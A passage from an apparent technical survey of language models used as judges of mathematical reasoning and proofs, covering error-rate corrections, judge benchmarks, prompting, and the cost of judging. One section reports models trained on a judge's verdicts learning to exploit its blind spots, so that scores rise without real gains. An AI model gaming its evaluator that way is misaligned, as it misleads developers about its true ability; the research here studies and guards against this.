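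The first method has one important advantage, which is that the developer can reuse the labels for later versions. It tolerates a change in the share of correct solutions, as Lee and colleagues show, but it still needs the TPR and TNR to stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when they don't. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges told right answers from wrong ones much less well when Gemma wrote them:

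| Estimate of Gemma's lead (true lead: 4.8 points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| First method, one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared labels made a wrong result much worse. Separate labels restored the right order but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and comparing the values before reusing any labels, but this check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, where the two models were virtually tied, there was no clear difference in J, yet correcting with shared labels put Gemma six to nine points behind.

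If the judge's error rates are the same for every version, the uncorrected scores already put the versions in the right order, given enough data, and correction only makes the estimated values more accurate. If the rates differ, the order may be wrong, and fixing it requires new labels for each version. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a correction that allows the judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs, but the developer still has to know something about the error rates. Labelling can take a long time for difficult mathematics. Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions took over 500 hours to label, including several rounds of review, so labelling as many for each of twenty versions would take more than 10,000 hours. A simple verdict on a school-level problem takes far less time, and a team could label solutions only for the few comparisons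 that decide something important.

### Training and testing with the same judge

If developers train a model on a judge's verdicts and then use the same judge to measure the model's progress, the evaluation is circular. Training pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts, including errors the judge misses.

The same formula gives the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, that share is 18% if the judge has GPT-5.5's rates and 30% if it has Claude Opus 4.8's. A model trained on the accepted solutions learns from the wrong ones as well as the correct ones. If it starts making more of the mistakes that the judge misses, the judge's TNR on its output falls and the model's pass rate rises, whether or not it solves more problems.

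Liu, Yu and colleagues observed this divergence in models trained to follow general instructions (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). When the judge giving the reward didn't reason before scoring, its scores kept rising during training while those of a separate, stronger judge began to fall. Something similar happens with judges of reasoning steps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites a case in which 43% of the reward a model had gained by training against a PRM disappeared when its responses were rephrased, because much of the gain had come from wording.

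Testing a model on new problems can't show whether it has learned to exploit the judge if the same judge supplied its training reward. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that scores rose on held-out questions as well as on the training set, but the judge that supplied the reward graded both. The result is evidence that the model didn't just memorise the training questions, but the paper acknowledges that it has no independent check by people or other judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a better design because it trains with one of two smaller models as the judge and uses GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, only for the final evaluation.

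A second judge is only partly independent, however, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. Repeated rounds of training on a judge's verdicts make this worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. A milder version of the problem arises without such training, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of twenty versions will tend to favour versions whose mistakes the judge misses. An answer key, or human-marked solutions that the developer never uses for training or selection, is a safer basis for the final comparison.

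## How accurately strong models judge reasoning steps

The objection's second premise is that judging steps well takes a very strong model. Researchers have tested this by collecting solutions, having people mark the errors, and scoring many prompted judges on the same set. Models improved at mathematics so quickly that each new test used harder problems, and judges that did well on one test often did badly on the next. The papers on these tests give F1 scores out of 100, so 69.0 corresponds to 0.69 on the scale used above.

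### School-level and competition problems

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest tests, dates from when GPT-4 was the usual judge. It uses school-level word problems and 2,999 of a small mathematics model's solutions to them, slightly more than half of which are wrong. Two annotators marked each solution, and a supervisor settled their disagreements. The judge had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it was not, identify the first wrong step and explain the mistake. Nearly half of the problems were "reversed", meaning that they gave the answer to an ordinary problem and asked for a number that had been removed from it.

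GPT-4-Turbo did best of the models tested. It rejected 91.8% of the wrong solutions but also 30.5% of the correct ones, and it identified the faulty step in only 48.8% of the wrong solutions. With three worked examples in the prompt, it rejected fewer solutions of both kinds (84.2% of the wrong ones and 17.0% of the correct ones), but it identified the faulty step only slightly more often (51.7%).

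Xia and colleagues report that GPT-4's macro F1 over steps on the same benchmark was 69.0 for ordinary problems and 52.2 for reversed ones. A judge that accepts every step can get close to 50 on this measure if most steps are correct, so GPT-4 was of little use for locating errors in the reversed problems. Xia and colleagues also built a set of 159 solutions to harder problems, all with correct final answers, so that the judge couldn't detect a mistake from a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 61.0 on the steps in this set.

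A year later, a team at Alibaba (not the one behind MT-Bench) published *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a larger and harder test of how well judges find the first error in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models, 400 of them to school-level problems and the rest to competition problems. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The judge has to name the step with that identity.

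Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the solutions with the help of reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more were added until three gave the same answer. About 30% of the solutions never reached such agreement and were discarded. These were probably among the hardest to judge, so the scores may slightly overstate the judge models' accuracy. In the hardest group, the first three experts all agreed on fewer than half of the remaining flawed solutions, so some of a judge model's apparent mistakes on such problems may be defensible readings.

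The main measure was balanced F1, averaged over four groups of problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. The open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o scored 61.9, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that QwQ was competitive with GPT-4o. But QwQ's score came from a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o's came from a single attempt. In a single attempt, QwQ averaged 49.1. That attempt used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next piece of text. This may work poorly for a reasoning model, so a fair single-attempt score for QwQ is probably between 49.1 and 71.5. o1-mini also made a single attempt and clearly outscored both models.

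GPT-4o's score fell from 79.2 on the school-level problems to 53.5 on the hardest group, while o1-mini's fell only from 93.2 to 82.4. Judges are most needed on the harder problems, because the share of right answers that rested on a wrong step rose from 3.5% in the easiest group to 51.8% in the hardest. By the end of 2024, Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with no special training in long reasoning, almost matched GPT-4o on school-level problems, scoring 78.6 in a single attempt.

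### Proofs by leading models

Fairly weak models wrote the solutions in both of those tests, and most of the problems had a final answer to check. Hard2Verify, the set of 200 solutions and 1,860 marked steps by Pandit and colleagues, is closer to what a developer of a leading model would have to grade. Its solutions were written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. More than three-quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, which have no short answer that a judge could have memorised. The annotators spent over 500 hours on the marking, and most of them had an advanced degree in mathematics.

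The annotators marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic was sound. The judge's prompt, reproduced in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), states the same rule. The annotators also counted a claim as wrong if the solution didn't justify it properly. Under these rules, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

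Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted judges, along with several PRMs, on three tasks. The table gives balanced F1 for some of the prompted judges:

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
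| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Scores are highest in the whole-solution column because a judge can reject a flawed solution even if it objects to the wrong step. This column is the relevant one for comparing two versions of a model. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 89.7%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.79, so about four-fifths of a true difference between two versions would appear in their pass rates. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, less than a fifth of the difference would appear.

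The weak judges failed by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. For o3 and gpt-oss-120B, the figures are about 95% and 62%. The judges differed little in how they treated correct steps, and the large differences in balanced F1 came almost entirely from the wrong ones. (GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy of 56% is still slightly better than a coin toss.)

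Pandit and colleagues examined faulty proof steps that one middling judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, had accepted. One proof, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated that an equation held in general but showed it only at a single point. Another, by Claude Sonnet 4, split the problem into cases and left one out. Mistakes like these are probably harder to detect than a bad calculation, because the judge has to work out what the proof should have contained.

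A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on what it is judging. When asked to identify the first error in a solution, Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. A good score on school or competition problems is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge proofs by strong models.

This evidence broadly supports the premise for hard proofs, since only six of the 23 prompted judges scored above 70 on individual steps. But two of those six were open-weight, and one of them, gpt-oss-20B, has only about 20 billion parameters, so a judge had to reason well but did not have to be very large.

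### What improves a judge, and what doesn't

Asking a weak, lenient judge to be stricter sometimes improves its judgments. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a prompt telling the judge to be "as critical as possible" raised F1 on ProcessBench for every model tested. The same prompt worked less well on Hard2Verify, where it didn't improve Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Such a prompt may help when the judge partly detects an error but lets it pass, but it can't help much when the judge misses the error entirely.

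Asking for a verdict on every step is more promising, at least for strong judges. A developer who wants only the first error can ask for it directly, or can ask for a verdict on every step and take the earliest rejection. Pandit and colleagues compared the two approaches:

| Judge | Asked for the first error | Asked about every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
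| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

They guess that the longer task makes the judge check each step more closely, which helps only if the judge can recognise a wrong step. They advise testing both prompts on the intended judge.

Step-by-step checking can also make a judge too strict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models on Olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. It used three published prompts, one of which demands a strict check of each step. Under that prompt, judges rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. This may be because a judge checking each step objects to a gap that the proof as a whole resolves. The judges on Hard2Verify mostly erred by being too lenient, so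 the same kind of instruction can correct one judge's bias and worsen another's.

Pandit and colleagues found that every model they gave more time to reason became a better judge. Some models have a setting for how long they reason before replying. Moving it from low to high raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 gained about nine points. Naik and colleagues found that more reasoning also makes a judge more likely to repeat its verdict when it judges the same proof again.

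Repeating a quick judgement did not have the same effect. Pandit and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B four to sixteen times at its low setting and took a majority vote on each step. The votes were hardly better than one low-setting run and never came close to a single run at the high setting. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding on majority voting over whole proofs. A developer with a fixed budget should probably spend it on one careful reading before paying for several quick ones, though this may not apply when every reading must accept the proof.

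Developers also sometimes have a model judge its own work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This is at least partly because Gemini's errors are harder to spot, since GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in the others, but Gemini may also be worse at spotting its own mistakes. All three models found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that weaker solvers make more obvious mistakes.

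### Advanced proofs, and rejecting them for the right reason

The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the calculations above come from VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests judges. It contains 888 proofs written by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. To select proofs that are hard to judge, Kong and colleagues had a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, check each candidate several times, and dropped those that were trivial for it to judge. Most judges would probably do better on a more typical batch of proofs, so the earlier calculations are closer to a bad case than to an average one.

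Experts with PhD-level training then read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error. They distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation, which need only a small correction. This addresses a weakness of first-error identification, since the earliest error in a proof may be trivial. In the polar-coordinates example, arctan(3/0) in step 4 would presumably be recoverable, since the angle it yields is right, and step 5 would contain the first fatal error.

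Kong and colleagues scored each judge in two ways. The simpler score counts only whether the judge correctly called the proof valid or invalid. The stricter one also requires its explanation to match the experts' analysis, so a judge gets no credit for rejecting an invalid proof over something harmless. TPR barely changes under the stricter score, because a judge that accepts a valid proof has little to explain:

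| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | TNR with the right reason | Balanced F1 with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.5's true negative rate (TNR) falls by about 18 points when a rejection counts only if the reason given is right, because about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 drops only three points, because it objects much less often and so makes fewer correct rejections for the wrong reason. Averaged over all eleven judge settings tested, TNR fell by 12.3 points and balanced F1 by 9.0.

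A developer who only wants to know what share of the proofs is valid can count the rejection of an invalid proof as correct even if the judge gave the wrong reason. But if the developer uses the judge's explanations to decide what to fix in the next round, the stricter scores, which require the judge to identify the real problem, are the relevant ones. Even the best judges do this for only a little over half of the invalid proofs.

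Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, compared the judges' explanations with the experts' and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. When it judged the proofs itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Comparing an explanation with a correct analysis is evidently far easier than producing that analysis, which is also why reference solutions can help a judge.

The judges' mistakes also differed in kind. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 cases it was too strict, for instance treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as an error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Most of these contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and many of the others were incomplete. Intern-S2-Preview rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. GPT-5.5's strictness contrasts with what Huang and colleagues found when they reviewed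 GPT-5-mini's objections to supposedly correct proofs: half of the objections were sound. The experts in the newer study examined each proof more thoroughly than a grader who only assigns a mark, which may explain why GPT-5.5 was so seldom right when it rejected a proof they had accepted.

### Results since July 2026

Published scores lag behind model releases. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came out in October but tested older models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error should lower the grade by a certain number of marks. The judge models then graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7.

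The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the official solution and the marking scheme, and without them none exceeded 0.53. Some models were again too generous. In a single attempt with full information, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.35 marks too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few.

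Partial credit is harder to judge than validity, because the judge has to find the error and decide how many points to deduct for it. The sample is small, and errors someone inserted into a correct proof may differ from those a model makes on its own. The study is decent evidence that models released before mid-2026 did worse than experts at this task, but weak evidence about newer models.

*LeanPRM* (2026) provides a result for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. It is a collection of proofs labelled by an automatic process built around Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. To audit the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 100 of the proofs without seeing the labels and name the first wrong step, if any. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct. If the labels are right, the model's false-alarm rate is about 2%, and almost certainly no more than about 10%.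 But Claude Opus 4.8 was already very good at accepting valid proofs, and its weakness was missing errors, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure.

Current models may well be better judges than the July scores suggest. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 had a balanced F1 of 76.0, against 65.9 for GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the same series. But Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most recent models on that benchmark, rejected fewer invalid proofs than any other.

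### Whether good solvers make good judges

If solving ability predicted judging ability, a developer could choose a judge from published rankings of solvers. Such a link would also explain why judging seems to need a very strong model. Pandit and colleagues found some support for it, as their ranking of judges roughly followed the models' ability to solve very hard problems. They suggest that judging may require a certain level of solving ability.

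Kong and colleagues found a much weaker link between proving and judging. For 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, they compared how well each model proved the results with how well it judged other proofs of them. They scored judging by balanced F1, with the right reason required. The Spearman correlation between the two abilities was only 0.214, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-5.5 was the best prover but scored 58.0 as a judge, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a much lower score for proving, scored 68.1.

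The two studies disagree less than these results suggest, because both found that weak solvers miss errors. When Kong and colleagues looked at the two halves of the score separately, better provers had a clearly higher TNR (correlation 0.784) but tended to have a lower TPR (correlation −0.492). The two effects largely cancel out in the balanced F1. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 63.7% of the invalid proofs for the right reason, the best rate of any model, but accepted only 53.3% of the valid ones. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120B, rejected 32.5% and accepted 95.9%. The studies differ on strong solvers, which mostly accepted correct work on Hard2Verify but often rejected it on these harder proofs.

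The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. Pandit and colleagues included many small and older models, and a correlation between two abilities is easier to detect when models vary widely in strength than when all are fairly strong. Kong and colleagues had only eleven data points, two of which were GPT-5.5 at different settings. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.214 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the true correlation could still be substantial. The interval for the correlation with TNR, about 0.35 to 0.94, excludes zero.

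A model that can solve a problem can't necessarily judge solutions to it. Zeng and colleagues found that models with similar scores for solving school-level problems differed greatly as judges. WizardMath, which was trained specifically to solve such problems, rejected only 0.5% of the wrong solutions. It seems to have been so closely fitted to the usual question-and-answer format that it couldn't follow the grading instructions.

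Pandit and colleagues also argue that judging is easier than solving, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a judge that accepts every step will agree with the experts on every correct step, and so match the solver's score. To score higher, it only has to catch slightly more errors than the number of correct steps it wrongly rejects. A better test would be whether a model can find errors in proofs of results that it can't prove itself.

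Naik and colleagues' results suggest that some weak judges have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The smaller open-weight models trailed the proprietary ones by only about ten points of balanced accuracy, and nearly all of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs. When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they found that the judges often either repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or supplied a missing justification without saying so and then accepted the proof.

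They then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts aimed at these failures. One prompt tells the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. In 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of twelve such prompts led gpt-oss-120B to the right error. Some of the prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3%, so the set isn't yet usable as a judge. But the result shows that a model can recognise far more errors than it reports under a general grading prompt, so a low score on these benchmarks doesn't always mean the model is too weak to judge.

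## What judging costs

The objection's third premise says that the judges good enough for the work are proprietary and expensive at the volume development needs. One formula gives the bill:

cost = judgements × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The repeats are the passes the judge makes over the same solution. The input is the instructions, the problem, the solution and anything else the developer sends. The output is everything the model writes, including reasoning that the developer never sees. According to Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, an October 2026 account of how the company runs its own judges, an output token costs four to six times as much as an input token at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

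### Why reasoning makes up most of the bill

A verdict such as "wrong, step 5" takes only a few tokens, but a reasoning model may redo every calculation in the solution to reach it, and the provider charges for the tokens this uses at the output price. OpenAI tells its business customers that a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, and so the total cost.

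*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that output made up most of the cost even for three low-priced judges that checked replies against lists of criteria. The share ranged from 56% to 88%, depending on the judge and on whether it received the criteria one at a time or all together. Hidden reasoning made up 44% to 93% of the output tokens.

Output adds little to the cost of judging when the developer turns reasoning off. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models and suppressed the reasoning of those that normally write it out. The verdicts were so short that the researchers left output prices out of their cost table.

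How much a judge reasons can affect its cost more than its price per token does. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 per 1,000 judgements for GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, mostly to choose between two replies or check an answer against supplied evidence. At OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price of $50 per million output tokens, this covers fewer than 250 output tokens per judgement. If the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 8,000 to check a long derivation, 1,000 judgements would cost $420.

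Limiting a judge's reasoning to save money is risky, since Pandit and colleagues' judges marked steps less accurately when their reasoning was cut short. A hard cap on output can be worse. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, found that models that always reason used up a ten-token limit before giving a verdict.

### A worked budget

Suppose a judgement takes 2,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, which is plausible for a careful reading of a long solution. In June 2026, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, one judgement costs $0.005 for input and $0.12 for output, or $0.125 in total.

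A team that tests 20 versions of its model on 1,000 problems, with four solutions to each problem, needs 80,000 judgements, which cost $10,000. If the judge wrote only 50 tokens per judgement, they would cost $460.

Training a model with reinforcement learning takes many judgements, because the judge has to grade each attempt before the model can learn from it. A run of 1,000 updates, each using eight attempts at 64 problems, produces 512,000 attempts, and grading them costs $64,000.

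The table repeats the calculation using the prices OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed in November 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI's standard price for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. It assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is probably not exactly true.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | One judgement | 80,000 test solutions | 512,000 training attempts |
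|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (June) | $2.50 / $15 | $0.125 | $10,000 | $64,000 |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | $5 / $30 | $0.25 | $20,000 | $128,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.336 | $26,880 | $172,032 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.084 | $6,720 | $43,008 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0042 | $336 | $2,150 |

Twelve independent readings of each test solution, the number Huang and colleagues used for their strictest rule, would raise the GPT-5.4 bill from $10,000 to $120,000. Their progressive method, which needed about a fifth as many tokens, would cut that to about $24,000.

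The cost of judging is a bigger obstacle in training than in testing. A company that trains its own models can easily afford $10,000 to compare 20 versions, though a university group may not be able to. Paying $172,000 for the rewards in one training run is a serious obstacle for most teams, and many projects need several runs.

Developers can avoid much of the training cost by using a judge for only a small part of the work. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to criticise its own steps. They had GPT-5 write critiques of 10,000 solutions, then discarded nearly half, including those whose verdict on the final answer disagreed with the answer key. At $0.125 each, the critiques would have cost $1,250, or about 25 cents for each one they kept. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards from the answer key and simple format checks, so they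 needed no judge for the training attempts, though this isn't possible for proofs.

### People cost far more

Having human experts grade the same solutions would cost much more. Pandit and colleagues' annotators took about two and a half hours per solution, so 80,000 solutions would take about 200,000 hours. The experts would have to work for five cents an hour to match GPT-5.4's bill of $10,000, or 13 cents an hour to match GPT-6.2 Astra's.

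The difference in cost is smaller for easy work. If a person could check a school-level solution in one minute, the judge's price of $0.125 per solution would equal a wage of $7.50 an hour. But the judge would also need fewer than 8,000 tokens for such a solution, which would lower its price.

Human labour can still be a large part of the budget, because checking the judge's accuracy requires expert labels. Labelling 100 long proofs at two and a half hours each takes 250 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $10,000, as much as grading all 20 versions with GPT-5.4 would cost.

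### Discounts that leave the judge unchanged

The simplest way to save money is to wait longer for the verdicts. OpenAI charges half price for requests that it may take up to 24 hours to answer, and its November price list includes this discount for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Judging the 80,000 test solutions with Astra would then cost $13,440 instead of $26,880. OpenAI also offers 40% off for an eight-hour window and 30% off for a two-hour window. The model is the same, so there is no obvious reason for the verdicts to get worse.

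These discounts suit comparisons of finished versions, which can usually run overnight. They are nearly useless for a judge that supplies rewards during training, because each update has to wait for the grades. If 1,000 updates waited two hours each, the run would spend about 83 days waiting.

With prompt caching, when many requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse its processing of that text and charge less for it. The match must start at the first character and usually must reach a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens on Microsoft's service. Microsoft's judge prompts used to put the material being graded before the grading criteria and examples, so the matching text ended early. Microsoft moved all the fixed text to the front, and the cached share of input tokens on one kind of traffic rose from under 1% to about 70%. In a small test, the rearranged prompts gave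 the same score as the originals in all 38 comparisons.

Caching saves much less when the judge reasons at length. If 70% of the 2,000 input tokens in the worked example came from the cache, GPT-6.2 Sol's bill would fall by only about 3%, because almost all of it is for output. For a judge that writes a 50-token verdict without reasoning, the same caching would save nearly 60%. Microsoft shortened its judges' output by about 30% with a more compact verdict format, but this shortens only the visible reply, not the reasoning.

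Combining questions in one request avoids paying repeatedly for the same input. Microsoft cut input tokens by 61% to 71% by scoring five or six qualities of a reply together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that giving a judge all the criteria in one request cut input by about two-thirds, but output by only 29% to 34%. The judge still had to work through every criterion. A developer who sends a separate request for each step of a solution can expect similar savings from merging them, but the judge may then check each step less carefully.

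Requesting several verdicts in one call also saves little. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) did this, and the provider charged for the input once but for each output separately. In the worked example, this would reduce the cost of four passes from $0.50 to $0.485.

### Using a cheaper judge

GPT-6 Luna costs one-eightieth as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so switching to a cheaper model can save far more than a discount. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the developer gives up.

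*Judging the Judges* (Soumik) reports that a more expensive judge can be no more accurate than a cheaper one. The study tested nine ways of correcting for biases, such as a preference for replies with headings and bullet points, on five judge models. With the same combination of corrections, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the reference verdicts 71.0% of the time at about 0.1 cents per evaluation, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 69.5% of the time at about 1.5 cents. A lead of 1.5 points on a few hundred comparisons could easily be chance, but the cheaper model was at least competitive at about a fifteenth of the price.

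Soumik's study mostly used pairs of chatbot replies, where a judge's style bias affects the verdict. Correcting that bias won't help a judge that can't tell whether a theorem applies. Norman and colleagues tested the same two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without Soumik's corrections. They measured how far each agreed with the reference labels beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot replies from the original GPT-4 study, Gemini scored 0.437 and Claude scored 0.440. On JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively right, they scored 0.578 and 0.633. Across all 21 judges, the gap between best and worst was more than four times as wide on JudgeBench, so preference tests make cheap judges look like better substitutes for expensive ones than they are.

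Li and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with the fees alongside. RewardBench consists largely of ordinary preferences, with some reasoning problems:

| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgements | RewardBench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | $4.81 | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 92.9% | 93.1% |
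| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 92.5% | 93.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench for 1/24 of the price, but scored 17 points lower on JudgeBench. Astra was the most expensive judge, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did as well on JudgeBench for half the price, and GPT-5.4 came within about two points for well under half. A developer who assumes that good judging requires the provider's top model may be paying twice as much as necessary.

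A less accurate judge also needs more solutions to detect the same improvement. A judge with half the Youden's J needs roughly four times as many, so it saves money only if each judgement costs less than a quarter as much. Luna's price is well below that threshold, but the developer would still have to find the extra problems and pay for the model under development to solve them.

### Escalating only the uncertain cases

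A cascade is meant to keep the accuracy of an expensive judge while using it less often. A cheap judge grades everything, and the developer sends only the uncertain verdicts to a stronger one. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, a proprietary service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. TypeSafe AI charges only for input, so 1,000 judgements cost about four cents. GPT-6 Astra costs 277 times as much.

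The cascade accepts JEV's preferred verdict if JEV gives it a probability at or above a threshold, such as 0.9, and otherwise GPT-6 decides. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 new pairs of replies. It sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6 and judged 93.4% of all the pairs correctly, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. The cascade was more accurate than GPT-6 alone because the two models made different mistakes and JEV usually had low confidence when it was wrong.

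Most of those pairs came from RewardBench, which tests something closer to ordinary preference than to checking a derivation. On the JudgeBench pairs, the cascade cost 67% as much as GPT-6 and was 0.7 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

JEV on its own came within about two points of GPT-6 on tasks where the verdict was visible in the text, such as checking whether a reply contradicted the supplied evidence. When the judge had to work something out, JEV trailed by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. The smallest gap in mathematics was 6 points, on RewardBench pairs that differ in their reasoning steps. Checking a derivation is one of these harder tasks, so a step judge built this way would have to escalate often.

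A live test on new material gives a better idea of the likely saving. Li and colleagues used 570 pairs of answers to questions on subjects such as science, mathematics and coding, where one answer in each pair was objectively correct. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The cascade also got 90.2% right, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6 alone. On the JudgeBench pairs, it saved only 9%.

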